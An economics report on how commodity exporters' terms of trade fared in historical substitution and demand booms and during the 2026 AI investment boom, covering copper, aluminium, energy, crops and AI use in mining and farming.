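The most common synthetic rubber is a different material from natural rubber, whereas synthetic indigo and nitrate are the same chemicals as the natural products. Natural rubber resists impact and tearing better, so makers of aircraft tyres and giant truck tyres preferred it. Radial tyres, which spread from Europe to North America and Japan in the early 1970s, also need a higher proportion of it. Farmers have no such reason to pay more for natural nitrate. The Soviet Union is a partial test of this explanation. It invested heavily in polyisoprene, the synthetic closest to natural rubber. Its imports of natural rubber fell slightly between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, while world trade in natural rubber grew by about 4 per cent a year.

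Growing demand also helped rubber. Total rubber use rose by 6.3 per cent a year as car ownership spread in Western Europe and Japan. Planters could not expand that fast, because a rubber tree yields nothing for about its first six years. Nitrate, by contrast, had to compete in a shrinking world market in the 1930s.

Rubber growers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand also cut their costs by breeding higher-yielding trees and finding chemicals that increased latex output, while Chile's ore got poorer. The World Bank study estimates that a 1 per cent rise in the price of natural rubber relative to synthetics lowers its market share by 0.14 per cent at first and by 1.22 per cent in the long run. For most commodities the price elasticity of demand, d, is below 1, so buyers get most of the gain from cheaper production. Competition from synthetics pushed d above 1 for natural rubber, so growers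 who cut their costs could win back enough sales to raise their total earnings. Many could also switch to oil palm.

### The industrial revolution

*Globalization and the Great Divergence* (Williamson, 2008) uses data for more than twenty countries in Latin America, Asia, the Middle East and the poorer parts of Europe. It finds that, excluding East Asia, their terms of trade rose by 1.5 per cent a year between the late 1790s and the late 1850s, to almost two and a half times their original level. British factories made cloth and iron goods more cheaply and needed more cotton, fuel and metal, while richer Europeans bought more coffee and tea. Railways, cheaper shipping and lower tariffs raised the prices that exporters received at home and lowered those they paid for imports.

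The size of the rise is disputed. Francis (2014), in *The Periphery's Terms of Trade in the Nineteenth Century*, discovered from Williamson's worksheets that the published graph mistakenly showed the series for Latin America. The correct series rises by 75 per cent from the 1800s to the 1860s, or about 0.9 per cent a year. However, Francis argues that the true rise was larger than in Williamson's data, because most of the series use prices from ports such as London and so, like Prebisch and Singer's British data, miss what exporters gained from cheaper shipping. In the decades before 1913, Canada's terms of trade show no trend when measured in British and American prices, but rise by 1 per cent a year in Canada's own prices.

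Terms of trade changed differently in countries that traded different goods. China's fell by four-fifths between 1796 and 1821 as opium, its main import, became more expensive. The prices of its silk, cotton and tea fell by 60 to 79 per cent over the century to the 1880s. Cuba's terms of trade halved because sugar prices fell.

Most of the exporters nevertheless fell further behind. Income per person in Asia was about 44 per cent below that of Western Europe in 1775 and 80 per cent below by 1913. The gap for Latin America widened from about 25 per cent to 59 per cent. On average, the gap between Western Europe and the poorer regions grew by about 27 percentage points before 1870, when export prices were booming, and by only 5 points afterwards.

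Williamson thinks the boom contributed to the gap. High export prices drew workers and capital into plantations and mines, while cheap imported cloth ruined local spinners and weavers. Economists call this Dutch disease. Manufacturing methods improve faster than farming methods, so the countries that lost their workshops also lost a source of future growth.

The evidence for this last step is indirect. In 35 countries between 1870 and 1939, a lasting improvement in the terms of trade went with faster growth in rich countries but not in poor ones. Williamson infers that the same held before 1870, when growth data are too scarce for such a test. India is hard to fit into this account because it lost much of its textile industry although its measured terms of trade did not improve between 1800 and 1890. Williamson attributes the loss to causes within India. Francis suspects that a series reconstructed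 from India's own prices would show a large improvement.

The income gap could also have widened even if high export prices had not harmed industries such as weaving in Bengal. If exports were a tenth of GDP, a high estimate for most of these economies in 1820, a yearly improvement of 1.5 per cent in the terms of trade added only 0.15 per cent a year to real income. Britain's income per person grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870, and better export prices alone could not have matched that growth.

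Unstable prices also hurt growth. Between 1820 and 1870 the terms of trade of the poorer countries fluctuated about three times as much as Britain's. *The Impact of the Terms of Trade on Economic Development* (Blattman, Hwang and Williamson, 2004) finds that from 1870 to 1939 volatility in the terms of trade affected growth much more than the long-run trend did, partly because foreigners invested less where prices were volatile. Williamson later calculated that if the poorer countries' terms of trade had been as stable as those of rich countries, their economies would have grown 0.16 percentage points faster each year, nearly a third of the difference in growth between the two groups.

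The boom ended in most places between 1860 and the 1890s. Railways were largely complete, industrial growth in Europe slowed, and high raw material prices had given inventors a reason to save on raw materials or replace them. Synthetic indigo and nitrate were therefore partly a result of the boom.

### China's boom and its end

China's economy grew by more than 10 per cent a year between 2002 and 2011, about as fast as the whole world economy might grow with transformative AI. It built cities, railways and power grids, and its use of refined copper roughly tripled while its GDP rose about two-and-a-half-fold. That implies an income elasticity of copper demand slightly above 1, well above the 0.6 in the earlier examples. But China was building its first modern infrastructure. Rich countries that grew because of AI would already have their wiring and might need less copper for each extra dollar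 of income.

Copper cost about $1,560 a tonne in 2002, $8,830 in 2011 and $4,870 in 2016. Adjusted for US inflation, the price rose to four and a half times its 2002 level and then fell by almost half. Oil stayed above $90 a barrel until the second half of 2014 and averaged about $43 in 2016. Cocoa, which China hardly bought, rose by only about a third in real terms between 2002 and 2011.

Copper mines took a long time to respond to higher prices. World output rose from about 13.6 million tonnes in 2002 to 16 million in 2011, or 1.8 per cent a year, while the real price rose by 18 per cent a year. If technology contributed nothing to the increase in output, the supply response (u) over those nine years was only about 0.1. Output then grew by more than 4 per cent a year until 2016, as mines planned during the boom opened while prices were falling. Over the full fourteen years, u was a little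 over 0.4. A copper exporter facing an AI boom could have a decade of very high prices before new supply caught up.

Exporters' incomes followed commodity prices. In real terms, copper producers as a group earned about five times as much in 2011 as in 2002, when prices were unusually low, and still about three and a half times as much in 2016. Oil exporters fared worse after the boom. The economies of Nigeria and Angola shrank as economic growth in sub-Saharan Africa dropped from about 5 per cent in 2014 to under 1.5 per cent in 2016.

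Most commodity exporters also gained from cheaper imports, because Chinese factories held down the prices of clothes, telephones and machinery. But manufacturers in the exporting countries had to compete with the same goods, as Indian weavers had once competed with Lancashire's cotton mills.

### The episodes in the price equation

The table sets the episodes side by side. Its last two rows use copper as the example, and real prices.

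| Episode | Main change | Price | Volume | Exporters' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate, 1913–1933 | Much higher r | Fell | Down by five-sixths | Collapsed |
| Indigo, 1897–1914 | Much higher r | Down by about two-thirds by 1904 | Down by about 95% | Collapsed |
| Natural rubber, 1948–1973 | Higher r, fast growth in demand | Downward trend | +3.3% a year | Falling prices offset at least part of the growth in volume |
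| Industrial revolution, about 1800–1860 | Higher demand, cheaper imports | Terms of trade up by 75% or more | Rose | Rose |
| China's boom, 2002–2011 | Higher demand, slow supply response | Up about 4.5 times | +1.8% a year | Up about 5 times |
| After the boom, 2011–2016 | Delayed supply | −48% | More than +4% a year | −35% |

The speed of substitution explains most of the difference in the effects of the three synthetics. Chilean nitrate lost about 9 per cent of its market share each year between 1913 and 1922, and natural rubber lost about 3 per cent a year. These rates only roughly approximate r, because they include buyers' reactions to changing prices. If world income grew by 10 per cent a year and the income elasticity were 0.6, demand at constant prices would grow by 6 per cent a year before any resource saving. That would offset substitution at the speed seen in rubber, but not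 at the speed seen in nitrate.

Historians write about nitrate and indigo because synthetic products ruined the exporters, and hardly anyone remembers the substitutes that never left the laboratory. A list of famous cases therefore makes substitution look more common than it is. Long price indices have the opposite problem, because their average trends leave out some of the worst losses. Grilli and Yang's index of 24 commodities, which starts in 1900, excludes nitrate and indigo because its weights date from the late 1970s, when both were hardly traded.

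War, depression and colonial rule also affected the outcomes, so the effects of technology and demand are hard to isolate. The cases show that an exporter can lose almost its whole market within twenty years, and that a demand boom can multiply export earnings within ten. They don't show how likely either outcome is for copper or cocoa. A better estimate of the risk of substitution would start from every commodity that developing countries exported in, say, 1900 and count how many lost their market to a substitute.

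### The industrial revolution as a precedent for AI

Of these episodes, only the industrial revolution matches transformative AI in scale, and during it exporters' terms of trade improved while their incomes fell further behind. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) warns that AI could make incomes diverge again. It overstates the earlier divergence by describing almost no income gap between regions in 1800, since Williamson's figures already put Asia more than 40 per cent below Western Europe in 1775.

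New technology reached poor countries slowly. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an analysis by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The paper argues that even a constant delay lowers a country's relative income more when growth speeds up. A country that adopts every technology ten years after the leaders has an income 26 per cent below theirs if they grow by 3 per cent a year, and 61 per cent below if they grow by 10 per cent. In the paper's central scenario, growth approaches 18 per cent a year, and the average income of developing countries ends up at about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

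The ten-year delay is a guess, and recent technologies have reached poor countries faster than that. Coefficient Giving cites work by Comin and Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries, in which poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones. But the gap has widened in how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Low wages are one reason to expect a delay in automating physical work. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000.

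Better export prices would close only part of the income gap between commodity exporters and leading economies. If AI improved an exporter's terms of trade by 5 per cent a year, and exports were 30 per cent of GDP, its real income would grow an extra 1.5 percentage points a year. After 25 years, its income would be 45 per cent higher than otherwise. But if leading economies grew by 10 per cent a year, a country ten years behind would need an income 160 per cent higher to catch up. Terms of trade and relative income can therefore move in opposite directions, as they did in the nineteenth century, so good copper prices would not necessarily lead to convergence.

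The nineteenth-century precedent differs from AI in some respects. The first factories made cloth, which millions of people in poor countries also made by hand, whereas AI's early gains are mostly in office work and software, which commodity exporters sell little of. Those gains may therefore destroy less local industry than cotton mills did, and they may also require less raw material per dollar of output. Nineteenth-century governments in Asia and Africa often could not protect their industries. American warships forced Japan to open its ports, and Britain ruled India. Most of today's exporters can set their own tariffs and negotiate over who builds a mine.

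With AI, substitutes may also follow a demand boom sooner. Synthetic indigo and nitrate took decades to develop in response to high raw material prices, and BASF alone worked on indigo for 17 years. But the United States built a synthetic rubber industry in about four years once the war made it urgent, using chemistry that already existed. If AI systems shortened laboratory work, a high copper price could lead to substitutes sooner than high cotton or indigo prices did. Exporters would then have less time than in the nineteenth century to save the proceeds or build up other industries.

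## Commodity prices and trade during the AI boom

The AI boom is a demand boom like the one that began in China around 2002, but so far it has needed far less raw material. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements study, puts AI investment worldwide at about $500 billion a year. The industry expects $3–4 trillion by 2030. Most of AI's measurable economic effects come from building data centres, because AI has hardly begun to raise output in the wider economy.

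### Who gained from trade in AI goods

The value of trade in goods that make AI possible, such as chips, electronic components and chip-making machines, grew by 16 per cent in 2024, 31 per cent in 2025 and 67 per cent in the first half of 2026. Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, gave these figures to Feng for *Betting on AI's Explosive Growth* (2026, in Chinese). AI goods make up less than 15 per cent of world goods trade but accounted for 47 per cent of its growth in early 2026. World trade grew by 8.3 per cent between 2023 and 2025. AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reports an estimate by the IMF's chief economist that it would have grown by about 4.6 per cent without AI products.

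Few countries sell AI computing hardware. Taiwan and Korea account for 62 per cent of net trade in it, and China and the United States for more than 75 per cent of net imports, according to the IMF's October 2026 outlook, as quoted in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). In December the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* also found that the export gains had gone mainly to a few economies.

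The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 per cent in 2026, Vietnam's by 8.4 per cent and Malaysia's by 5.2 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the world. In its forecast, 32 economies account for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The IMF calls this a "split global economy". The worst-placed countries import energy and sell little to the technology industry, and many of them are poor. Whether commodity exporters sell or buy oil has mattered most to them in 2026.

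### Import prices rose first

US export prices for goods with high AI content rose markedly over the two years to mid-2026, while prices of other goods fell or barely moved. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that AI firms increased their investment much faster than chip makers did, so buyers bid up the price of a limited supply of chips. Export prices in Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore rose faster than import costs, and national income there grew much more than real GDP. In Korea, five firms earned 43 per cent of export revenue in early 2026, up from 27 per cent two years before.

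By contrast, the terms of trade weakened in countries that were expanding their digital infrastructure. Aldasoro and colleagues found this decline in economies with higher scores for AI infrastructure, and attributed it partly to the higher cost of servers and chips. The OECD simulation projected cheaper manufactures and services, but it leaves out the production of AI itself and so cannot simulate a chip shortage.

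Higher prices for AI equipment probably cause only a small loss for most commodity exporters. If a country imports AI equipment worth 1 per cent of its GDP and the price rises by 30 per cent, it loses 0.3 per cent of GDP. A cocoa exporter that imports equipment worth 0.1 per cent of GDP loses 0.03 per cent. The BIS result is a correlation, and economies with good digital infrastructure differ from others in many ways, including how much energy they import. Some of the measured price rise may reflect better chips rather than higher prices for the same chips, a problem that also affects long price series for machinery.

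### Commodity prices from 2023 to 2026

Commodities got cheaper for most of the boom. Energy prices fell in each of the three years to 2025, and food prices fell by 21 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The World Bank's *Commodity Market Outlook October 2025 Tokyo* (2025) forecast that the Bank's overall index would fall by another 7 per cent in 2026, which would have been the fourth yearly fall in a row, for a total decline of 36 per cent. AI investment was not strong enough to hold up commodity prices in general, but the slump followed a price surge of about 125 per cent between 2020 and 2022, so it doesn't show that AI had no effect.

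Copper and aluminium were among the exceptions, and their prices rose in 2025. At the time, the World Bank said data centres could push energy, copper and aluminium prices above its forecast.

Then war broke out in the Middle East at the end of February 2026 and almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) forecasts a large rise in prices instead of the previously expected fall. The table combines its forecasts with those in the World Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts*. All figures are changes in yearly average prices.

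| Commodity | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Brent crude oil | +32% | −13% |
| Natural gas, Europe | about +60% | −8% |
| Natural gas, United States | little change | +6% |
| Metals | +25% | −3% |
| Food | +10% | +7% |
| Coffee, cocoa and tea | −24% | +3% |
| All commodities | +23% | −7% |

The World Bank's forecasts for metal prices help to separate the AI boom from later shocks. In January 2026, when the boom was already well known, the Bank expected metal prices to rise by less than 1 per cent that year. It raised the forecast to 17 per cent after the war began, and to 25 per cent by October. Events during 2026 must explain most of the increase. These could include developments in AI, since trade in AI goods sped up in 2026 when the WTO had expected it to slow. But the war, falling mine output and the threat of tariffs were also surprises.

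### Copper

The benchmark price of copper in London reached a record $14,779 a tonne in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). It had begun the year at $12,571.

The share of copper that goes into data centres follows from three numbers in S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026). A data centre contains 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, unless it mines cryptocurrency, which takes less. Companies added about 20 gigawatts, or 20,000 megawatts, in 2025. The world used about 28 million tonnes of copper that year. Taking 35 tonnes per megawatt,

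20,000 × 35 = 700,000 tonnes,

which is 2.5 per cent of world use. With 30 tonnes the share is 2.1 per cent, and with 40 tonnes it is 2.9 per cent.

This figure includes ordinary data centres for websites and company records, so AI's share is smaller. But it leaves out the copper in the power plants and lines that supply data centres, which S&P Global expects to need 1 million tonnes a year by 2040. Adding that amount to what data centres use now would bring the total to only 6 per cent of current copper use. Electric vehicles used 2.6 million tonnes in 2025, nearly four times as much as the data centres themselves.

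A small share of demand can move the price noticeably. With u at 0.1, as during China's boom, and d at 0.2, removing 2.5 per cent of demand would lower the price by about 8 per cent, or roughly $1,000 a tonne at the price of early 2026. The higher price that this demand supports helps Zambia and Peru, but the effect is far smaller than the price rise during China's boom.

Chile, which mines about a quarter of the world's copper, had its lowest second-quarter output in about 19 years because of ageing mines, poorer ore and operating problems. Its state copper commission expects output to fall by 2.6 per cent in 2026. In the trade report *Copper's Record Rally Collides With Chile's Weakest Output in Years*, Calloway (2026) attributes the rally in copper prices to this shortfall and sees little sign of a sudden jump in demand. If Chile's copper sells for 25 per cent more than in 2025, its copper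 earnings would still rise by about 22 per cent despite the expected fall in output.

Fear of American tariffs also raised the price of copper. Traders shipped refined copper to the United States before a tariff could take effect, which left less for buyers elsewhere, according to IANS's *Copper hits record high above $14,500 on US tariff fears* (2026). This stockpiling brings purchases forward, so prices may fall when it stops.

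The war affected copper by raising the price of sulphuric acid, which some mines use to dissolve copper out of the ore, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). The acid is made from sulphur. The Middle East produces a quarter of the world's sulphur, and half of the seaborne trade in it passed through the Strait of Hormuz.

Forecasters disagree about how much copper use will grow. S&P Global expects it to reach 42 million tonnes in 2040, an increase of 14 million. The IEA expects an increase of about 7 million, according to *Acid test* (2026), a report on Mining.com. Several large mining companies and Google supported the S&P Global study, and mining companies benefit when investors expect a shortage. Even in S&P Global's forecast, data centres and their power supply would account for only about a tenth of the increase, assuming 35 tonnes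 of copper per megawatt for the 36 gigawatts that S&P Global expects companies to add in 2040.

AI builders are also replacing copper with optical fibre in the cables between server racks, which could save 4 to 5 tonnes per megawatt, or about an eighth of the copper used. This is resource saving (r) within the boom itself, although S&P Global considers it minor.

### Aluminium and specialist minerals

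Aluminium also reached a record price in 2026. The most obvious cause is the loss of exports from the Middle East, which before the war supplied just under 20 per cent of the aluminium used in the United States and more than 10 per cent of that used in the European Union and Japan. Builders prefer copper inside data centres because it is safer in hot, cramped rooms, but the high-voltage lines that feed them contain more aluminium than copper. If data centres and their lines used as much aluminium as data centres use copper, they would take about 1 per cent of the more than 70 million tonnes of primary aluminium that the world produces each year.

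AI hardware matters more in the markets for minor metals. The IEA lists gallium, germanium, tantalum, tungsten and tin among the materials in chips, servers and storage. Prices of strategic minor minerals started rising in 2024 and have since more than doubled. The price of tungsten rose sixfold.

Strong demand was only one reason prices rose. Export controls also split some markets, and the IEA found that gallium now costs about five times as much in Europe as in China. AI demand alone would not produce such a gap, because a freely traded metal would cost about the same everywhere. A mining country that sells to Chinese refiners may receive less than the European price suggests. Because these markets are small, even a sixfold price rise changes national income in very few countries.

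The energy transition adds much more than AI to demand for the minerals used in batteries, grids and wind turbines. The IEA attributes about 75 per cent of the growth in demand for key energy minerals in 2025 to the energy sector, which leaves at most a quarter for AI, defence and everything else.

Commodity prices can be low even when demand is growing quickly. Demand for lithium grew by about 25 per cent a year over the past two years, but mines had expanded even faster. The resulting low prices led companies specialising in lithium to cut their investment by around 40 per cent in 2025.

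### Oil and gas

Data centres run on electricity, and power stations burn very little oil, so AI has almost no direct effect on the 2026 oil price. The World Bank expects world oil supply to fall by 5.2 per cent in 2026 and consumption by 2.5 per cent. That fall in consumption, alongside a 32 per cent price rise, implies that the price elasticity of demand, d, is only about 0.1 over a year, which is why a loss of supply changes the price so much.

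Several oil exporters could not benefit from higher oil prices. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 per cent in 2026 and those of Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain by more than 10 per cent, because the war disrupted their production and shipping. Iraq's terms of trade improved because it exports little besides oil, but it gains little from a higher price on oil it cannot deliver.

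Gas has a stronger link to AI. Data centres used about 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and will need more than 1,000 in 2030, according to IEA figures in Chief Investment Officer's *Emerging Markets Are Benefiting from the Commodity Cycle*. Renewables should provide almost half of the increase. If gas provided all the rest, about 280 terawatt-hours, and gas plants turned half of their fuel's energy into electricity, they would burn 560 terawatt-hours of gas. That is about 55 billion cubic metres, or 1.4 per cent of the roughly 4,000 billion the world uses each year. Spread over six years, it would add less than a quarter of a percentage point to yearly demand growth.

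Gas prices in 2026 also suggest that the war affected gas markets more than AI did. The United States is one of the two main builders of data centres, and S&P Global expects data centres' share of US electricity use to rise from 5 per cent to as much as 14 per cent by 2030. If AI were the main force in gas markets, American prices should have risen most. They hardly changed, while European prices, which depend on imported liquefied gas, are heading for a rise of about 60 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because American gas had already become more expensive in 2025 and the capacity of US terminals limits exports. However, the price that matters to developing countries that export gas is that of liquefied gas in Europe and Asia, where the war was decisive.

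### Crops

Food prices rose in 2026 because of a very strong El Niño (a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall), attacks on Black Sea grain shipments, costlier fuel and fertiliser, and greater use of vegetable oil for biodiesel. Coffee and cocoa prices fell because harvests recovered. The World Bank doesn't mention AI in its account of these markets.

AI could affect crop prices only by raising incomes, and that effect is still tiny. If AI had raised world income by 1 per cent since 2023, demand for food would have risen by half a per cent, assuming an income elasticity of 0.5. A drought or a good harvest easily outweighs an increase of that size. The fall in food prices between 2022 and 2025 is not evidence that AI has raised farm productivity either.

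### Commodity terms of trade in Africa in early 2026

Rahman's comparison of the IMF's commodity terms of trade index in January–February and March–May 2026 mostly reflects the oil shock, so it is a weak test of how the AI boom affected Africa's exporters of copper, cobalt and tantalum. The index rose by 23 per cent in Gabon and 18 per cent in Angola, both fuel exporters. It rose by only 0.3 per cent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the continent's largest copper producer, and fell by 2.8 per cent in Kenya. Import prices rose in all 51 economies, as one would expect when nearly all of them import fuel. Rahman did not estimate how much of any country's change came from the war.

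The choice of months also leaves out much of the effect AI may have had on prices. Copper had already set a record in January, as The Brussels Times' *Copper prices reach record high* (2026) notes, so the comparison excludes the earlier rise.

The World Bank's full-year forecasts for 2026 imply a gain for some commodity exporters and a loss for others. If copper rises in line with metals, by 25 per cent, a country with copper exports worth 20 per cent of GDP and oil imports worth 5 per cent would gain 5 per cent of GDP on copper and lose 1.6 per cent on oil, a net gain of 3.4 per cent. A country with the same oil imports and coffee exports worth 10 per cent of GDP would lose 2.4 per cent on coffee and 1.6 per cent on oil, or 4 per cent in total. If data centres account for 8 percentage points of the rise in the copper price, as in the earlier calculation, they add 1.6 per cent of GDP to the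 copper exporter's gain, about as much as it loses on oil. The coffee exporter's loss comes from good harvests, which lower coffee prices, and the war, which raises oil prices.

### Building AI and using AI

Building AI infrastructure raises demand for copper, chips and power. Any resource savings, higher output from farms and mines, and cheaper imports would come from using AI, and none of these effects is yet large enough to show up in world prices. Commodity prices during the construction boom therefore provide little evidence of AI's later effects, just as iron prices during Britain's railway construction provided little evidence of how cheap freight would later affect wheat prices.

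Aldasoro and colleagues expect inflation to follow a similar pattern, with investment raising prices first and productivity gains lowering them later if those gains spread. The median estimate in the studies they reviewed is that AI will add about 0.5 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, but the estimates vary widely. The IMF also notes that studies of single tasks find large gains, while economy-wide data show modest effects. A copper exporter that expected 2026 prices to last would be assuming that the building phase continues indefinitely.

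Data centre construction could add less to growth in copper demand even if it keeps expanding. The WTO expects spending on AI infrastructure to grow by at least 30 per cent in 2026, and analysts expect growth of 10 to 20 per cent in 2027. If the copper used in data centres grows at the same rate as spending, it would add about 0.75 percentage points to world copper demand growth in 2026 and 0.25 to 0.5 points in 2027.

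An actual slump in AI investment would have a larger effect. The IMF estimates that a decline in AI investment could lower world GDP by 0.4 per cent by 2028. If companies also built only half as many data centres, copper demand would fall by 1.25 per cent from the missing data centres and, with an income elasticity of 1, by another 0.4 per cent from lower incomes. The copper price would drop by about 17 per cent over a few months, with d + u at 0.1, and settle about 6 per cent below its original level over several years, with d + u at 0.3. Both falls are small compared with the drop of almost half that followed China's boom. However, copper companies raised their investment by 8 per cent in 2025, and new mines that opened during a slump would push the price down further. Oil and crop prices would fall much less, since only lower incomes would reduce demand for them.

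These figures leave out financial markets. A crash in technology shares would make lenders more cautious, and indebted commodity exporters could face higher borrowing costs just as their export income fell. Importers of digital equipment would at least get cheaper chips, and Korea's and Taiwan's gains would shrink.

Economists at Moody's Analytics warned that a long war could end the AI boom by raising energy costs and interest rates, AFP reported. The copper exporter in the example would then face higher oil prices and lower copper prices at the same time. In the World Bank's adverse scenario, Brent averages $105 a barrel in 2027 instead of $79, which costs the country about 1.7 per cent of GDP. A 17 per cent fall in the copper price costs another 3.4 per cent.

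## AI in mines, on farms and in materials research

AI's effects on commodity supply and demand are not yet visible in world prices, but engineers and economists have measured some of them at single mines, in office buildings and in a few hundred villages. These effects add to supply growth (s) or resource saving (r) in the price equation. Many of the measurements come from companies that sell or use the technology.

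### Looking for copper with AI

KoBold Metals, a Californian company, uses machine learning to look for copper, cobalt, nickel and lithium, and its Mingomba project in Zambia is the best-known test of this approach. KoBold drills where its predictions about the rock are least certain, rather than on the usual regular grid, so that each hole rules out as many wrong predictions as possible. Most of the ore at Mingomba lies more than 1,200 metres down, and a single hole takes about three months and costs about $1 million, as KoBold's president told Mining For Zambia. *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (Caers, 2025) describes the method as much more efficient than grid drilling, and Mingomba as the only significant use so far of AI to plan exploration. Caers's research group at Stanford University worked on the project, so this assessment is not independent.

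Geologists knew of the deposit long before KoBold arrived, and earlier owners drilled into it in the 1990s, so it is hard to say how much copper AI added. Two years before KoBold bought in, Mining Weekly (2020) reported 135 million tonnes of ore at 3.65 per cent copper. KoBold estimates 247 million tonnes at 3.64 per cent. According to Lester's *Mingomba*, no independent expert has published a report on that figure, though The New York Times saw a separate assessment that supported its scale.

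The two estimates work out at 4.9 and 9.0 million tonnes of copper. But the 2020 resource statement also gave a total of 8.5 million tonnes, presumably by including lower-grade ore, and the press was already quoting 247 million tonnes of ore when KoBold had only two drill rigs running. AI may therefore have added between 0.5 and 4 million tonnes of copper. It probably improved the quality of the known ore more than the quantity, since Bloomberg's *KoBold starts work on Zambian copper mine* (2026) credits KoBold with finding a previously unknown rich zone.

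AI has not brought forward the opening of KoBold's copper mine in Zambia. The previous owner planned to start production around 2028 and reach 160,000 tonnes a year. KoBold plans to produce 300,000 tonnes a year from the early 2030s, at a cost of $2.3–2.5 billion (Kumwenda-Mtambo, 2026, *KoBold Metals targets early-2030s copper output at Zambia project*). Mine plans slip so often that 2028 may never have been realistic. The new date could slip too, because the mine will be about 1,700 metres deep in a very wet district, and KoBold has never built a mine.

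At full output, Mingomba would raise Zambia's copper production by a third and add 1.1 per cent to the 28 million tonnes of copper the world uses each year. With d + u at 0.5, AI would lower the copper price by about 2 per cent even if the whole mine were attributed to it.

Evidence from other places is thinner. MineTRACE, an AI system for finding gold in Western Australia, gave high rankings to the sites of six discoveries that were not in its training data. One was 53 kilometres from the nearest catalogued gold deposit. However, *MineTRACE* (2026) notes that six finds are too few for statistical validation, and that the high rankings partly reflect low scores across most of the state. A count of successes also leaves out highly ranked places where drillers found nothing. A mining engineer quoted by the University of Utah says that many "AI discoveries" lie in areas that geologists already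 knew. Mining executives interviewed for The Northern Miner's *AI's application still clouded by hype* report modest efficiency gains, mostly in managing data and checking its quality.

### From discovery to production

A discovery adds to supply only when a mine opens. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) covers 232 mines discovered after 1990. The 203 now operating took 14 years on average to go from discovery to production. The other 29, which have feasibility studies but no production yet, will take nearly 30 years on current plans, mainly because of permits. The 14-year average underestimates the wait for new discoveries, because a deposit found in 2010 can be among the operating mines only if it took 15 years or less. The comparison with the 1990s, when lead times were supposedly a fifth as long, has the same flaw.

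For copper alone, the average time from discovery to production is 17.5 years, according to S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026). At that pace, a deposit found today would produce metal in about 2044. Zambia had the longest lead time of any country in S&P Global's *United States Ranks Next to Last in Development Time for New Mines* (2024), at 34 years, and Mingomba will roughly match that, counting from the drilling of the 1990s.

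Explorers found 263 major copper deposits between 1990 and 2025, but 165 have yet to produce anything, and 135 of those lack a finished feasibility study. AI that made engineering studies cheaper could therefore matter sooner than AI that finds more ore, though it would not remove political obstacles. Ecuador, for example, granted the Loma Larga gold project an environmental licence in June 2025 and revoked it four months later, after protests by Indigenous groups and farmers who feared for their water.

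New deposits still matter in the long run. Companies found more copper in the 1990s than in all the years since 2000, and they now drill to about 600 metres on average, nearly 50 per cent deeper than in 2010. Better exploration may therefore mostly keep supply from falling.

### Driverless trucks and better mills

Technology for existing mines takes effect much faster. In 2023, Freeport-McMoRan announced driverless haulage at its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, and all 33 trucks were running by October 2025, according to the company's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026).

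The longest record comes from the Pilbara region of Australia, where Rio Tinto began trials of driverless trucks in 2008. In 2017 each driverless truck ran about 700 hours more than a conventional one, roughly an extra month of round-the-clock work, and loading and hauling costs were about 15 per cent lower per unit. These are the company's own estimates, and it may have put the driverless trucks on the routes that suited them best.

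If loading and hauling make up a third of a mine's costs, cutting the cost of that work by 15 per cent lowers total costs by 5 per cent. For the mine's owner, this is much like a 5 per cent price rise. With u at 0.3, output rises by 1.5 per cent. If every mine in the world made the same saving over ten years, s would rise by 0.15 percentage points a year, which would lower the price by about 0.3 per cent a year.

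Driverless machines make up only about 4.2 per cent of the trucks, drills and loaders in mines, according to Mining Technology, but the number of driverless haul trucks is growing quickly. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026, including some that can run without a driver but don't yet. China had 3,843 of them, up from 562 two years before. Chile, the only other developing country among the four largest users, had 208 in 2025, fewer than Australia or Canada.

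AI can also help run the mills that grind ore. At Freeport's Bagdad mine, a model that recommended settings to operators helped to raise throughput to more than 85,000 tonnes a day, 10 per cent more than in the previous quarter, according to McKinsey, a consultancy that writes about such projects partly to win clients. Softer ore or fewer breakdowns could also have contributed, since the comparison covers only two quarters at one site. Freeport's leaders estimated that using the same approach across the company's mines in the Americas could yield 200 million pounds of copper a year, about 91,000 tonnes or 0.3 per cent of world use, without spending $2 billion on a new mill. Such a gain happens only once, and if the copper content of a mine's ore falls by 2 per cent a year, a 10 per cent rise in throughput makes up for about five years of decline.

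### Forecasts and advice for farmers

Farming has better-designed trials than mining, but the best of them tested the value of information, not AI. Fiona Burlig and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana to receive a long-range forecast of when the monsoon would start, an offer of insurance, or neither. Farmers who learned the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who learned they would come earlier spent more on seed and other inputs. The forecast came from a statistical method, but AI models have since made similar forecasts cheap to produce, and in 2025 India's government sent AI-based forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

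Forecasts like these mainly help farmers avoid wasting seed in bad years and make full use of good ones. They could therefore raise average harvests a little, but could also make prices swing more, because millions of farmers who get the same forecast will expand and cut back planting together.

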